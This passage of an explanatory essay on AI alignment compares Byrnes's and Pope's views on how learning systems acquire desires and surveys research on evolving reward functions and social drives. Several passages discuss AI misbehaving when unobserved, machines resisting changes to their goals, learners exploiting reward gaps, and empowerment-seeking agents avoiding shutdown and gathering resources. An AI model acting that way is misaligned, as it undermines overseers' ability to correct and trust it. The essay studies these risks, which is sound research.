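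Turner's claim that reward need not become the goal can be reconciled with Byrnes's account. Turner describes learners that never explore every source of reward, so their desires stop well short of fully matching the reward function, while Byrnes describes where the process leads if it continues. How closely a given machine's desires would come to match the reward function depends on how much it explores, how long its critic keeps learning, and whether it can prevent updates it doesn't want.

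Byrnes considers under-sculpting's dependence on the starting point a minor problem. He worries more that the concepts an agent values will change as it learns. Suppose a machine wants to be helpful, and someone is unhappy in a strict religion. Talking them out of their faith fits some parts of "helpful" and conflicts with others. According to Byrnes, a person in doubt would keep imagining the case and checking how it felt, in effect consulting their innate social rewards. A machine with a fixed desire for "helpfulness" but no such rewards couldn't do this, so it might form a preference almost at random or replace the concept with new ones that it doesn't care about.

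One reader replied that models like Claude already reason in detail about unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions from human text and later training. The reader also thinks much of morality comes from culture and argument, which can change what people feel as well as what they believe. For instance, hardly anyone before the eighteenth century had utilitarian intuitions, but some people today feel them strongly. Byrnes partly anticipates this reply in his essay, arguing that strange science fiction scenarios are not really unfamiliar to a language model, because the internet is full of such stories and people's reactions to them.

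### Stopping some updates and allowing others

The simplest way to prevent over-sculpting is to stop all desire updates after a set time. In machine learning, early stopping often works because a network tends to learn the general pattern first and the accidental details of its data later. Byrnes doubts that desires follow this order. If the wrong desire forms first, stopping early preserves it. A child who misleads people and sometimes gets caught sees their annoyance immediately, so the child may learn "don't get caught" before "don't mislead". Both rules require the child to think about what the other person believes, so "don't mislead" is not obviously simpler.

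He therefore looks at ways to block only some updates. In 2023 he proposed finding a concept such as "human flourishing" inside a trained machine, making it a very strong desire, and preventing any other desire from becoming as strong. He has since become more pessimistic about this plan, mainly because of the problem with changing concepts.

A machine could also protect its desires from change, as people sometimes do. Byrnes has never smoked because he does not want to start wanting cigarettes. Someone campaigning for nuclear disarmament would refuse a drug that made them content with the world as it is. Whether this is good for the designers depends on how good the machine's desires were to begin with. Byrnes expects most capable machines to resist changes to their goals, but he does not think this is inevitable, since people are often glad that their desires have changed with age.

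Human social instincts may block updates in a more useful way. Byrnes imagines a button that would destroy a planet of happy aliens, too far away for anyone to find out, in exchange for a small bubble tea for his spouse. He would refuse to press it because he finds the thought of the aliens suffering unpleasant in itself. A machine whose rewards depend only on what others can observe lacks this reaction, so each time it breaks a rule unnoticed and achieves its goal, reward strengthens the habit.

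On his account, the brain's predictor for thoughts about other people updates only when someone is present, so people do not gradually lose their concern for absent friends. A similar rule would help the household robot. If its weights changed only when it could see a person in front of it, it would learn nothing from the recording. But its weight on helping would still fall when the three people accepted help in silence, unless it could also detect that they were pleased.

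Blocking updates can also preserve mistakes. If the thought of a spider causes fear, and the brain treats that fear as evidence that the spider is dangerous, encountering thousands of harmless spiders may not correct the mistake, and the person may need carefully planned exposure therapy. Byrnes considers rewards that depend on thoughts necessary, but not sufficient, for any safe machine that learns by reinforcement. Curiosity is one such reward, and he thinks it makes a machine harder to align.

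### A body with needs

Food is more rewarding to a hungry person than to a full one. A fixed reward of 1 per meal does not capture this, and it would encourage an agent to eat forever. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, made the reward depend on the state of the body. H is the level of something the body regulates, such as energy. The drive D(H) measures how far H is from its set point, the level the body tries to maintain. The reward is the fall in drive from one moment to the next:

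r = D(H_t) − D(H_t+1)

Suppose the set point is 10 and the drive is the squared deficit, (10 − H)². The reward for a meal that raises H by 3 then depends on the level of H when the agent eats it.

| Level before | Drive before | Level after | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 7 | 9 | +27 |
| 7 | 9 | 10 | 0 | +9 |
| 9 | 1 | 12 | 4 | −3 |

It might seem that an agent could earn more reward by starving itself and then eating. But falling from 10 to 4 costs it 36, and returning to 10 earns back only 36. If γ is 0.9 and the meal comes one step later, the 36 it earns counts as 32.4, so the agent loses 3.6 overall. More generally, adding up the discounted rewards from the first moment onwards gives

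total reward = D(H_0) − (1 − γ) × [D(H_1) + γD(H_2) + γ²D(H_3) + …]

The starting drive D(H_0) is already fixed, so the agent gets the most reward by keeping its future drives as small as possible. Keramati and Gutkin proved that these two goals are equivalent and used the model to explain several findings about animals, including that hungry animals work harder for food and that rats that regularly receive alcohol, which lowers their body temperature, learn to warm up before the dose.

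A need of this kind can be satisfied, after which the agent has reason to do something else. In this respect it resembles human wants more closely than a score with no upper limit does. An agent that has eaten enough may still cause harm by hoarding food or guarding it from others to avoid future hunger. It is also unclear how far the model extends to social motives, because although people can have enough company for one evening, fairness has no obvious set point.

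The body need not be physical. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), gwern's essay on why brains and artificial networks learn so differently, notes that training on robot data had not helped models with other tasks, although robots had benefited from models trained on text. This evidence concerns ability, and it gives little reason to expect that arms and legs would change what a machine wants. A body may matter for motives mainly because some of its quantities can go wrong, and a simulation can supply such quantities.

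### Several drives in place of one score

One advantage of making a separate prediction for each need is that an animal can adjust as soon as its needs change, as the salt-deprived rats did.

Dulberg and colleagues tested this idea in simulations (*Having "multiple selves" helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds*, 2023). Their agents had to keep several internal quantities near their set points by moving between resources in different places. One type of agent used a single network that learned from one overall measure of success. The other had a separate network for each need. Each network predicted how well every possible move would serve its need, and the agent made the move with the highest predicted total across the networks.

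Suppose a hungry agent's food network scores moving left at 5 and right at 1, while its water network scores left at 0 and right at 3. The totals are 5 for left and 4 for right, so the agent goes left. Once it has eaten, the food scores might fall to 1 for left and 0 for right. The totals are then 1 for left and 3 for right, so it goes right to drink.

The agents with separate networks kept their needs in balance better than the agents with one network. They coped better when the environment changed, and their advantage grew with the number of needs. They also explored more without any added randomness, because different needs became urgent at different times and led them to different places.

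These results support the claim that separate drives help an agent look after itself. They bear less directly on shard theory, because Dulberg and colleagues built the division between drives into the agents, whereas in shard theory one network develops its own divisions through experience. The agents also had no needs that concerned anyone else.

aintelope, a project that began in 2022 in response to Byrnes's work, set out to build agents with a wider range of instincts. Its members collected more than 60 candidates from neuroscience and other sources. They planned to test whether a few simple instincts could produce complex behaviour and shorten training, and later whether they could lead groups of agents to help each other. The project relied entirely on volunteers until September 2023, when the Foresight Institute began funding two members for six months. By early 2024 the team had built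 a simulated savanna and worked on agents with several instincts, but their report on that period contains no measurements that would answer the original questions.

The two funded members, Roland Pihlakas and Joel Pyykkö, published a set of tests called *From homeostasis to resource sharing* in 2024. Its eight main environments test whether agents can keep their needs within limits, balance several objectives and avoid using up shared resources. In *BioBlue* (2025), Pihlakas and colleagues gave language models simplified tasks of this kind. Some models kept a quantity near its target for a while and then began increasing it without limit, or concentrated on one objective and neglected the others. A language model can apparently understand a target and still not treat the need as met when it reaches that target.

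Pope suggested a way to get several drives without separate networks. Researchers have trained language models on passages labeled good or bad, so that a user can later request good text by supplying that label. Pope proposed adding labels for politeness, factual accuracy and other qualities. A simple program could then switch between labels according to the situation, much as the rat's brain switches its response to salt. This would let designers control several qualities of the text, but it would not give the model any needs unless the program responded to something that could run low.

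### Other agents

Many human motives concern other people, so an agent trained alone may have no chance to learn them. Training it alongside other agents may not be enough. Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, trained pairs of agents that each had to maintain their own internal state. In one condition, an agent could observe its partner's state. In another, the partner's state directly affected the agent's own. Across three simple environments, the agents learned to help only when their states were coupled, and not when they could only observe their partner's state.

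The drive formula shows why. Suppose an agent at level 7 has a meal worth 3 units, and its partner is at level 4. Eating the meal would give the agent a reward of 9, while giving it away would reduce the partner's drive by 27. If the agent receives a fraction c of that reduction as reward, giving is better for it when 27c is greater than 9, or when c is above one third. If c is zero, the agent eats the meal no matter how much it knows about its partner's hunger.

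This fits Byrnes's observation that some sociopaths understand what justice requires and do not care. It also shows that designers can produce simple helping behavior by choosing the reward. However, the designers specified whose distress would count and how the agents would feel it, and explaining how a human brain does this is the hard part of Byrnes's problem. The simulations don't show whether coupled agents would help strangers, or a partner that the coupling did not cover.

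### Learning during use and a staged childhood

The brain never stops learning, while most AI systems have separate periods of training and use. Byrnes thinks a powerful machine must keep updating its world model, because it cannot achieve much if its knowledge stays fixed. He is less sure that it must keep updating its desires, since a planner can pursue an old desire in a new situation without such updates. But the updates let it form habits, which save it from working out familiar plans again, so stopping them might make it somewhat less capable.

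Continued learning may let a machine come to care about new friends, as a person can after moving to another country. But it also allows the over-sculpting that Byrnes fears. Pope worries that if systems choose their own training data or redesign themselves, their values could change over many rounds without anyone noticing. He wants his method for detecting such changes to catch even those that nobody thought to check for, such as a model unexpectedly becoming fonder of geese.

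A staged childhood is the candidate with the weakest support. Alan Turing suggested educating a machine like a child, and gwern asks why developers don't train AI through clear developmental stages. Children seem to learn in spurts, often with a period of mistakes before each new ability. gwern thinks this resembles training with a step size that repeatedly rises and falls. Performance gets worse while the steps are large, then improves beyond its earlier level once they shrink again.

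None of this shows that stages shape what a child wants. Children also do not appear to choose especially informative experiences. They may watch the same video hundreds of times, and gwern spent weeks as a child making Mario jump into a pit because the sound was funny. An addendum to Pope's interview with Filan cites a study in which image classifiers with different architectures learned images in much the same order. Pope takes this as evidence that training is not very sensitive to its details. If he is right, a carefully staged childhood may matter less than what the child experiences overall. The two-weight network that learned to head for the coin or for the end of the level shows that order can matter in principle, but no one has shown this for social motives in a large network.

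### Whether the differences from the brain matter

Pope doubts that making AI systems more brain-like would be worth the effort. He told Filan that the changes he could imagine would either make little difference, happen anyway as models grew, or make the systems less safe. Since he thinks generalisation depends mostly on training data, he expects other learning rules to lead to similar results. He thinks replacing gradient descent with random variation and selection gives a worse version of the same thing, and that more complicated gradient methods usually do too.

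Pope also pointed to research led by Nora Belrose of the research group EleutherAI. Her team had developed a method for finding the internal representation of truth in transformers, the usual architecture for language models, and it also worked on an older type of network without special adjustment. Pope found this encouraging because some researchers fear that methods for understanding one architecture will fail when developers switch to another.

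gwern's essay supports part of this view. Researchers have been proposing brain-like learning rules since 1949, and so far none has clearly outperformed backpropagation, the standard method for calculating gradients in a network. This gives developers little reason to expect that copying the brain's rule would make their systems more capable. It leaves open whether the brain's rule would produce different motives, since those studies compared performance.

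Byrnes has no objection to gradient methods as such. His brain-like machine keeps desires separate from beliefs, chooses plans by predicted reward, and can have innate rewards that respond to its thoughts. Most reinforcement learning for chatbots instead rewards what a model writes or does. Byrnes argues that such rewards will eventually teach a capable machine to misbehave whenever it can avoid detection. For him, the important question is therefore whether a machine has the right kind of rewards and updates its desires at the right times. A close match between brain activity and a language model's processing of text would not show whether it does.

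Pope gave a partial answer, arguing that developers can already reward a model's thoughts. In one experiment, researchers trained a classifier to recognise positive sentiment from a language model's internal activity, then used it to push that activity towards more positive text. But the classifier had learned from only 200 positive and negative examples, and Pope said that a search for the internal state with the highest score would probably find one that fooled it. A reward based on thoughts can have as many gaps as one based on behaviour, and a learner can exploit the gaps in either.

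Researchers could test the two positions against each other by giving the same simulated childhood to a policy-gradient agent, a planner whose critic always learns, and a planner whose social predictors learn only when others are present. Pope's view suggests that all three should develop similar motives if their experiences are similar. Byrnes's view suggests that the third should keep helping when nobody can see it, and that the other two should gradually stop. Existing simulations do not make this comparison. The evidence favours Pope on how networks learn about the world, while Byrnes's account of social motives is more specific but mostly untested.

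gwern's conjecture sounds relevant to this dispute but is mostly about something else. It dates from 2024, with later revisions, and proposes that people generalise better than artificial networks because the brain has an enormous number of connections and learns from a small, varied set of experiences with very large updates. A network trained this way would memorise little and make many mistakes for a long time, then settle on simpler and more general solutions. He suggests trying it with perhaps 100 trillion weights and about 100 million words, after smaller tests on arithmetic.

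gwern discusses values only in a short passage of the essay, where he suggests that such a network could learn the principles behind a large body of moral writing instead of a collection of examples and tricks, and so become a "genuinely moral AI". He proposes no drives, rewards or social instincts, and he rates the whole proposal as unlikely. Even if he is right about generalisation, a network can fully understand a moral principle without wanting to follow it, so the motivation would still have to come from somewhere else in its training.

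## Whether gradient methods can evolve human-like drives

One possible source of human-like motivation is an outer loop that searches for suitable reward functions. Evolution produced human drives through a search like this over hundreds of millions of years. A designer would need a much faster search that still produced something like human drives, and a fast search could easily fail to do that.

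### Two nested searches

Let η stand for the numbers that define a reward function r_η, such as how much reward an agent gets for sharing food, and let θ stand for the agent's weights. The two loops are then:

inner loop: θ ← θ + α × (slope of the expected reward r_η with respect to θ), repeated for a lifetime

outer loop: change η so that the trained agent has a higher fitness F

The agent learns only from r_η. F affects it only through the reward function it starts life with.

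Suppose an agent shares its food with probability σ(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)) and gets a reward of η for sharing. Its expected reward is ησ(θ). If its whole lifetime consists of one learning step, then

θ' = θ + αησ'(θ)

where σ' is the slope of σ. Let its fitness after learning be bσ(θ'), so that b is the effect of sharing on fitness, which can be positive or negative. A small change in η then changes fitness at the rate

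dF/dη = b × σ'(θ') × α × σ'(θ)

At θ = 0 and η = 0, both slopes are 0.25. With α = 4, the result is b × 0.25 × 4 × 0.25 = 0.25b. In this example, the outer loop moves η by four times this amount. If b is 1, the next agent starts with η = 1, learning raises its θ from 0 to 1, and it then shares 73% of the time instead of 50%. If b is −1, the next agent starts with η = −1 and learns to share only 27% of the time.

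The outer loop therefore creates a drive to share only if sharing improves the agent's score on the outer objective. The calculation is the same whether the benefit comes from partners who return the favour, partners who attack agents that refuse, or a designer who rewards sharing. Human generosity may have arisen from some mixture of such causes, but a positive b does not ensure that the learned drive resembles human generosity.

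The toy case also shows that a search may not produce a drive. If the outer loop can change the agent's starting θ as well as η, the slope of fitness with respect to the starting θ is also 0.25b, so the search moves as readily towards an innate habit of sharing as towards a reward for it. Once the habit is strong, selection hardly maintains the reward, because it adds little. This matters for shard theory because a reward can teach an agent new ways of sharing in new situations, whereas a habit only repeats the old one.

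### Three ways to run the outer loop

The calculation above uses calculus to find a meta-gradient. An evolution strategy estimates the same slope by training agents with different settings and comparing only their final scores. In the toy case with b = 1, a computer could train one agent with η = 0.5 and another with η = −0.5. Their fitnesses would be 0.622 and 0.378, giving an estimated slope of (0.622 − 0.378) / 1, or about 0.24. The exact slope is 0.25.

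With many parameters, the computer varies them all at once. In *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning*, Miconi (2021) made many randomly altered copies of a network, ran each copy for a full lifetime, and added up the alterations, weighting each by its copy's score. He also paired every alteration with its exact opposite, as in the toy case, which improved the results considerably. A genetic algorithm repeatedly copies the fittest candidates with random changes, sometimes mixing them, without estimating a slope. Because it can keep several different kinds of candidate at once, it is less likely to commit early to one solution.

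Natural selection looks most like the genetic algorithm, but under certain assumptions it also follows a gradient. Grimmer, in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, considers organisms that reproduce without sex and whose genes can take any numerical value. If the genes vary only slightly within the population, then from one generation to the next

new average = old average + genetic variance × slope of log fitness + noise

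This is a gradient step with genetic variance as the step size. With a variance of 0.04 and a slope of 0.5, the average gene value moves by 0.02 in one generation.

Grimmer then asks what the fitness landscape would look like for young birds that must learn to identify predators. Each mistake carries a small chance ε of death, so a bird's chance of surviving childhood is (1 − ε) raised to the number of its mistakes. If ε is 1%, a slow learner that makes 60 mistakes survives with a probability of 0.55, and a fast learner that makes 20 survives with a probability of 0.82, even if both end up equally skilled. Selection therefore favours whatever speeds up learning, including drives that teach the right behaviour early. A designer who scored agents only at the end of training would miss this advantage.

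The derivation removes one objection, that gradient methods are the wrong kind of process to imitate selection. But a designer who wants human drives still needs a simulated world in which such drives raise fitness, and the derivation does not supply one.

### What simulated evolution has produced

*Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992) tested whether creatures could learn when natural selection was the only feedback. The simulated creatures lived among food, obstacles and carnivores, and their world gave them no rewards. Each creature had an action network that determined its moves and an evaluation network that rated its situation. Genes fixed the evaluation network for life but set only the starting weights of the action network, which then changed through reinforcement. A creature with bad evaluation genes could get better at running towards carnivores.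 Populations that both evolved and learned survived to the end of the simulation more often than populations that did only one.

In *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, Batali and Grundy (1996) argue from simulations that an innate system for judging actions has to evolve along with the actions it judges. For example, a taste for shellfish is useless to an animal that has no way of opening the shells, but without that taste the animal won't practise opening them.

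*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) gives the clearest example of a useful reward that differs from fitness. It defines the best reward function for an agent as the one that produces the highest expected fitness across the environments the agent might be born into. Each agent in the experiment lived for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid divided into four rooms, with food in one corner and water in another. The corners varied between agents, so no fixed route could be innate. An agent gained one point of fitness for each step on which it was not hungry. Eating relieved hunger for one step, but the agent could not eat while thirsty. After the agent drank, thirst returned with a probability of 10% at each step. Drinking did not directly add to fitness.

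Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions that depended only on whether the agent was hungry and thirsty. The best one was:

| State | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 0.5 |

The important difference is between the first two rows. A hungry agent loses 0.04 more reward per step if it is also thirsty, which gives it a reason to find water before it has learned that water makes eating possible. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one penalized thirst, and a penalty of about 0.04 worked best. Agents with much stronger rewards for avoiding thirst stayed hydrated but ate too little.

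In the experiment, an agent with unlimited time could have learned the value of water from a reward only for eating. A drive to drink helps because the agent has limited time to learn. Singh and colleagues therefore define the best reward for a particular kind of learner in a particular world. This complicates attempts to evolve human drives, since drives that suit a slow-learning human child may be useless to a machine that learns differently, in which case the search would drop them.

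They also tested every candidate reward on a coarse list rather than using evolution or gradient descent. Other researchers later applied genetic programming, which evolves small pieces of code, to the hungry-thirsty world. They found a better reward than the exhaustive search had, because their method could use values between those on the list.

*Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) simulates evolution without a central program choosing which agents reproduce. Agents in a simple physical world hunt for food, give birth and die depending on their age and energy, and each inherits its parent's reward function with small changes. Starting from random rewards, populations evolved a positive reward for food, as expected. But even in this simple world, the same selection process produced two different rewards for movement. In some populations the reward became slightly negative,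 which saves energy, while in others it became strongly positive and made the agents wastefully active.

A fixed world also leads to fixed rewards. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, observes that the goals of real organisms arise from within and change with their surroundings. He uses simulations to test an algorithm whose rewards also keep changing. Changing rewards are more lifelike, but they would make it harder for a designer to check a drive once and rely on it afterwards.

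### Experiments with meta-gradients and large networks

*What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng et al., 2020) used meta-gradients to learn a reward function over many lifetimes. In one of its small worlds, an agent could collect three kinds of object. The value of each kind changed from one lifetime to the next, but one was always bad, one was always mildly good, and the third could be either. The learned reward encouraged new agents to try the uncertain object early in life and then settle on whatever had turned out best. It also worked for agents with different controls and for agents that used a different learning rule. An innate habit would not have transferred to agents with different controls, because the same movement would no longer lead to the same object. This is encouraging evidence that gradient methods can find drives that guide learning. The drives here concerned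 exploration, and fitness was the agent's own total score.

*Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (Wang et al., 2018) came closer to a social motive. Groups of agents played two games in which selfish play leaves everyone worse off. In one, apples grow only if somebody takes time away from eating to clean a river. In the other, apples stop growing back if the players pick too many. Each agent learned from its own apples and from an extra internal reward that a small evolved network calculated from how all the players were doing.

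Cooperation did not develop when agents met at random and each agent's internal reward evolved according to its own success. It did develop when the researchers matched cooperative agents with one another. It also developed, even in random groups, when all members of a group shared an internal reward network that evolved according to the group's success. In terms of the toy case, the sign of b depended on how agents met and whether the researchers measured individual or group success. The experiment also gave each agent direct access to its partners' rewards, which a human brain does not have.

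*Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025) describes the most capable system from this line of research. Oh and colleagues used meta-gradients to discover a learning rule from the experience of many agents in many environments. The rule outperformed existing hand-designed rules on a standard set of 57 Atari games, and it performed well on games that were not used to discover it. This shows that an outer loop can work at a scale far beyond small grids. But the rewards still came from the games, so the people who wrote the games determined the agents' aims.

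Miconi had shown something similar on a small scale. He evolved the innate weights of a 70-unit network, and how readily each connection changed, on 14 simple memory tasks. After 1,000 generations, the network could learn to judge whether two consecutive signals were the same, a task that was not used in its evolution. It received a reward after each attempt based on how well it had done, but the reward itself did not evolve.

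In 2026, two researchers tested what evolution adds to later gradient learning when parents pass on nothing they have learned. They trained each network briefly by gradient descent and bred from the best learners, but each child inherited a slightly altered copy of its parent's weights from before that training. On a task of sorting items by their attributes, even after 4,000 generations, the evolved networks performed no better before any training than networks had at the start. But they learned much faster, mastering the task in 148 rounds of training, compared with 1,597 for networks that had not evolved. On a second task, balancing a pole, the evolved networks kept the pole up for about five steps out of 1,000, no better than an untrained network, although their choices of left and right overlapped with those of networks that had mastered the task.

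This experiment is good evidence that evolution can produce a hidden readiness to learn, as it may have done in infants. It is not evidence about drives, because it evolved starting weights and used a fixed measure of success. Together, the experiments show that an outer loop can find rewards for food, water, exploration and, in favourable conditions, cooperation, but nobody has evolved anything like guilt or friendship.

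### Why the gradient is hard to compute

A real lifetime has far more than one learning step, and η affects all of them. For a single weight, the influence of η on the weight changes at each step as follows:

new influence = old influence × (1 + α × curvature) + direct effect of η at this step

Curvature here means how fast the slope of the expected reward changes as the weight changes. The first term causes most of the trouble because it multiplies the influence at every step. If the factor is 1.01, an early influence grows about 21,000 times over 1,000 steps. If it is 0.99, only 0.004% of the influence is left. When training is chaotic, so that tiny early differences lead to very different agents, the gradient can be enormous but useless. It correctly describes the effect of an infinitely small change in η but doesn't predict the effect of a change large enough to matter. An evolution strategy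 works better because it compares changes of a definite size and averages over many of them.

Computing exact gradients also requires a record of the learning process. One copy of a billion weights takes about two gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so storing every step of a million-step lifetime would take two million gigabytes. Programmers can recompute some steps instead of storing them, which takes longer, or compute the gradient through only the last part of a lifetime.

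That shortcut, called truncation, biases the search against drives whose benefits take a long time to appear. Suppose a reward for play lowers a young agent's fitness by one unit per step for 50 steps, then raises it by half a unit per step for the next 500 because of the skills the agent has gained. Over the whole period, play adds −50 + 250 = 200 units. If the search follows each change for only 50 steps, it measures a loss of 50 and removes the drive. Zheng and colleagues reduced this problem by training a separate network to predict how much the agent would earn in the rest of its life. Their method depends on accurate predictions, and the benefits of childhood play or friendship would be hard to predict.

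Some rewards can't be differentiated. A designer might want a circuit that is either present or absent, such as a face detector, so there is no gradient to follow from one to the other. Reinforcement learning methods reduce this problem because they can estimate the effect of a choice from its outcomes, without a formula for how the world works. But the structure of the reward function is harder to search than the strengths of its terms, and evolutionary methods are better at searching it.

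Any method that proceeds by small steps has trouble producing drives with several parts. In Byrnes's account, sympathy needs a way to recognise thoughts about people and a way to link those thoughts to feelings. Suppose the reward for helping is the product η₁ × η₂, with one number for each part, and both start at zero. Changing either number alone leaves the product at zero, so the gradient is zero. In animals, each part may first have evolved for some other purpose. The designer of a simulation would have to know those purposes or wait for both parts to arise together by chance.

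Finally, the outer loop needs many lifetimes. Miconi evolved networks of 70 units over 1,000 generations, with 1,000 networks per generation and 400 trials per network, for a total of 400 million trials. A company training one very large model cannot afford to train thousands of them to find out which rewards to use.

### What evolution strategies for large models change

Evolution strategies can train language models with billions of weights, although until recently most researchers assumed they couldn't, because random changes in so many directions would mostly cancel out. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu and colleagues (2025) adjusted all the weights of such models using only about 30 altered copies at a time, and got better results than standard reinforcement learning on a test of arithmetic reasoning. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) reduced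 the computation needed for each altered copy. A full random change to a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights needs nearly 17 million random numbers, whereas a change built from one column and one row needs 8,192. Each of these simpler changes is crude, but averaging many of them gives a more detailed change to the table.

These results make it plausible to search over the starting weights of a large model, even when parts of the process are not differentiable. They do not reduce the computation that the inner loop needs. Both methods score the answers of a finished model, so one evaluation takes seconds or minutes. In an evolved-drive experiment, one evaluation is a whole lifetime of learning, and generating the random changes more efficiently does not shorten it. The drives may take few numbers to specify, perhaps a few thousand, and evolution strategies could search a space of that size well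 before 2025. The practical route is probably to evolve drives in small agents and then test whether the same drives work in large ones. They may not transfer, because Singh and colleagues found that the best reward depends on the learner.

### The genomic bottleneck

All of these methods would let a designer use as many parameters as the computer can hold, whereas natural selection was limited by the size of the genome. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, estimates that the human genome can hold about 750 megabytes, since each of its three billion letters carries two bits. Much of that is repetitive, and the rest has to specify the whole body. Selection can also add only a handful of bits per generation.

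Very little of what ancestors experience can therefore reach their descendants. Grimmer estimates that an unbroken line of people who each heard 20,000 words a day would have heard 730 billion words in 100,000 years, more than twice the amount of text used to train GPT-3. Almost none of it could be stored in their genes. This limit, known as the genomic bottleneck, may explain why innate drives are so crude. The genome has room for a circuit that responds to sugar or to a baby's cry, but not for instructions for every family quarrel.

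The genomic bottleneck may also help. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev and colleagues (2024) used a small network to generate the weights of a much larger one. This compressed the weights by several orders of magnitude, keeping the regularities and dropping the details. The large network still performed well without further training, and in some cases it adapted better to new tasks.

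A designer could impose a bottleneck on drives by charging for complexity:

score = F − λ × (number of bits needed to describe η)

Suppose a reward for calming a crying infant takes 20 bits to encode and leads to a fitness of 0.95, while a table of the best response to each of 1,000 situations takes 2,000 bits and leads to a fitness of 1.00. If the penalty per bit, λ, is 0.0001, the simple drive scores 0.948 and the table scores 0.80. But a reward for silence might take only 10 bits. If it led to the same fitness as the calming reward in the simulation, it would score 0.949, the highest of the three. A bottleneck favors simple drives whether or not they are kind, so the simulated world has to include cases in which the unkind version fails.

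### The dispute over the evolution analogy

In *If Anyone Builds It*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use evolution to warn that AI systems may come to want something other than what training rewarded, much as natural selection for reproduction produced people who use contraception.

Pope objects to comparing training with evolution and compares a training run to one human lifetime instead. Natural selection could shape a person's values only indirectly, through the genes behind their reward circuits and learning process, while a developer acts directly on what a model does and can correct it at every step.

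Pope's argument is convincing for ordinary training, but it does not reassure anyone who wants to evolve drives, because a nested search deliberately restores the two levels. Its outer loop scores the finished agent on F and can change only η, just as selection could change only genes. If the search succeeds, the agent will want whatever its evolved rewards have taught it to want, and those wants may diverge from F as far as human wants diverge from reproduction when people use contraception. Someone trying to recreate human motives intends this divergence, but has no direct way to specify which motives the agent should acquire.

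One critic of Yudkowsky and Soares argues that selective breeding is a better model of training than natural selection. Breeders choose the environment and decide which animals reproduce, just as developers choose the data and the rewards. Over some ten thousand years, people bred wolves into dogs with lower levels of stress hormones and a strong hormonal response to human faces, and many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked. The critic thinks gradient descent should do better still. It adjusts every weight on every example instead of relying on chance mutations, and it can build complex concepts into a network, whereas a dog's genome contains no concept of a good companion.

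Dog breeding shows that deliberate selection can produce affection for another species fairly quickly, and it is the best evidence that an outer loop could do something similar. This evidence is clearly limited, because breeders started with a social mammal that already had most of the necessary drives, and they mostly changed the strength and targets of those drives. They also selected for behaviour they could see. The critic admits that a dog with superhuman intelligence might fill the world with contented dogs and ideal owners, and leave out actual people.

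Yudkowsky and Soares make a more specific argument about the genetic bottleneck. Our ancestors did better if they looked like good friends, and with few genes available, the simplest way to build a creature that looked like a good friend was to build one that was a good friend. They think honesty evolved similarly, because genes could not encode a complete guide to lying, and people had to look honest in many situations long before they were clever enough to know when a lie was safe. Gradient descent can store huge numbers of conversational patterns, so it depends much less on such simple solutions. It can fit each situation separately, producing honesty where honesty is rewarded and something else where it is not. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that gradient descent would not produce human results even in a training environment exactly like that of early humans.

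This argument is plausible as history, although nobody has tested it, and it gives a good reason why imitating the ancestral environment might fail. It is weaker against a nested search, because designers can make the evolved part as small as they like. If η had only a few thousand bits, the outer loop could not store a guide to lying in it, just as evolution could not store one in the genome. The inner loop would still have room to learn when lies are safe, but so does the human brain, with its 100 trillion connections. Many people learn when lies are safe and still dislike lying, presumably because their innate rewards keep working afterward.

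This reply does not answer a second argument from *If Anyone Builds It*. The book's supplement predicts that evolution would not produce human motives again if it were rerun from the jellyfish stage, and notes that most evolved animals lack them. Male lions, for example, routinely kill other males' cubs. Biologists have guesses about why people became different but no complete theory, so a simulation of a tribe would probably leave out at least one important cause. The two outcomes for the reward for movement show that a small difference can change a simulation's result.

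### Whether a search would find social instincts

Byrnes shares this pessimism for a different reason. He thinks that fairness, guilt, pride, affection and the desire for revenge come from innate reactions that suited life in small groups of hunter-gatherers. A machine that designs solar cells needs none of them. If the outer loop selects for success at useful work, sympathy would not help and might hurt, so b in the toy case would be zero or less. He points out that sociopaths, autistic people and everyone else differ greatly in their social drives, yet each group includes capable people.

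If the outer loop instead trained many agents to cooperate in a shared world, Byrnes expects them to develop social instincts, but he can't say which. Human social instincts respond to crude signs of a person nearby, and they apply unevenly to other creatures, so the same person may grieve for a dog and run a factory farm. The agents' instincts would be about one another and would respond to crude signs of another agent. Byrnes thinks it is impossible to know in advance whether they would treat the first people they met as friends, rivals or objects.

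A commenter who debated this with him replied that developers would raise such agents in realistic simulations with human characters. The commenter argued that an agent that had grown up with convincing simulated people would surely recognise real ones, just as people easily see minds in animals and even in objects. This explains how an agent would recognise people, but it does not fully answer the factory farm example, because the farmer knows that a pig has a mind.

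### Curiosity and empowerment

The same commenter held that the search for human drives is much easier than Byrnes believes, because only a few simple ones do most of the work. The main ones are curiosity and empowerment. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can affect what happens next. In a world without chance, it is

empowerment = log₂(number of different situations the agent can bring about)

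A child in a locked room who can reach only two places has an empowerment of 1 bit. With a key that gives access to sixteen places, the child has 4 bits. An agent that seeks empowerment will want keys, money, skills and allies, since these increase what it can do. It will also avoid death without any innate fear of it, because a dead agent can bring about only one situation, so its empowerment is log₂(1), or zero.

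One attraction of the idea is that nobody would have to evolve or copy hundreds of circuits. Useful rewards are rare in a complicated world, and curiosity and empowerment give a learner something to pursue in the meantime. They also help with nearly every other goal, so different searches should all find them. In the same way, the commenter argues, children learn to want status because it gives them influence. The commenter regards revenge as ordinary planning done while angry.

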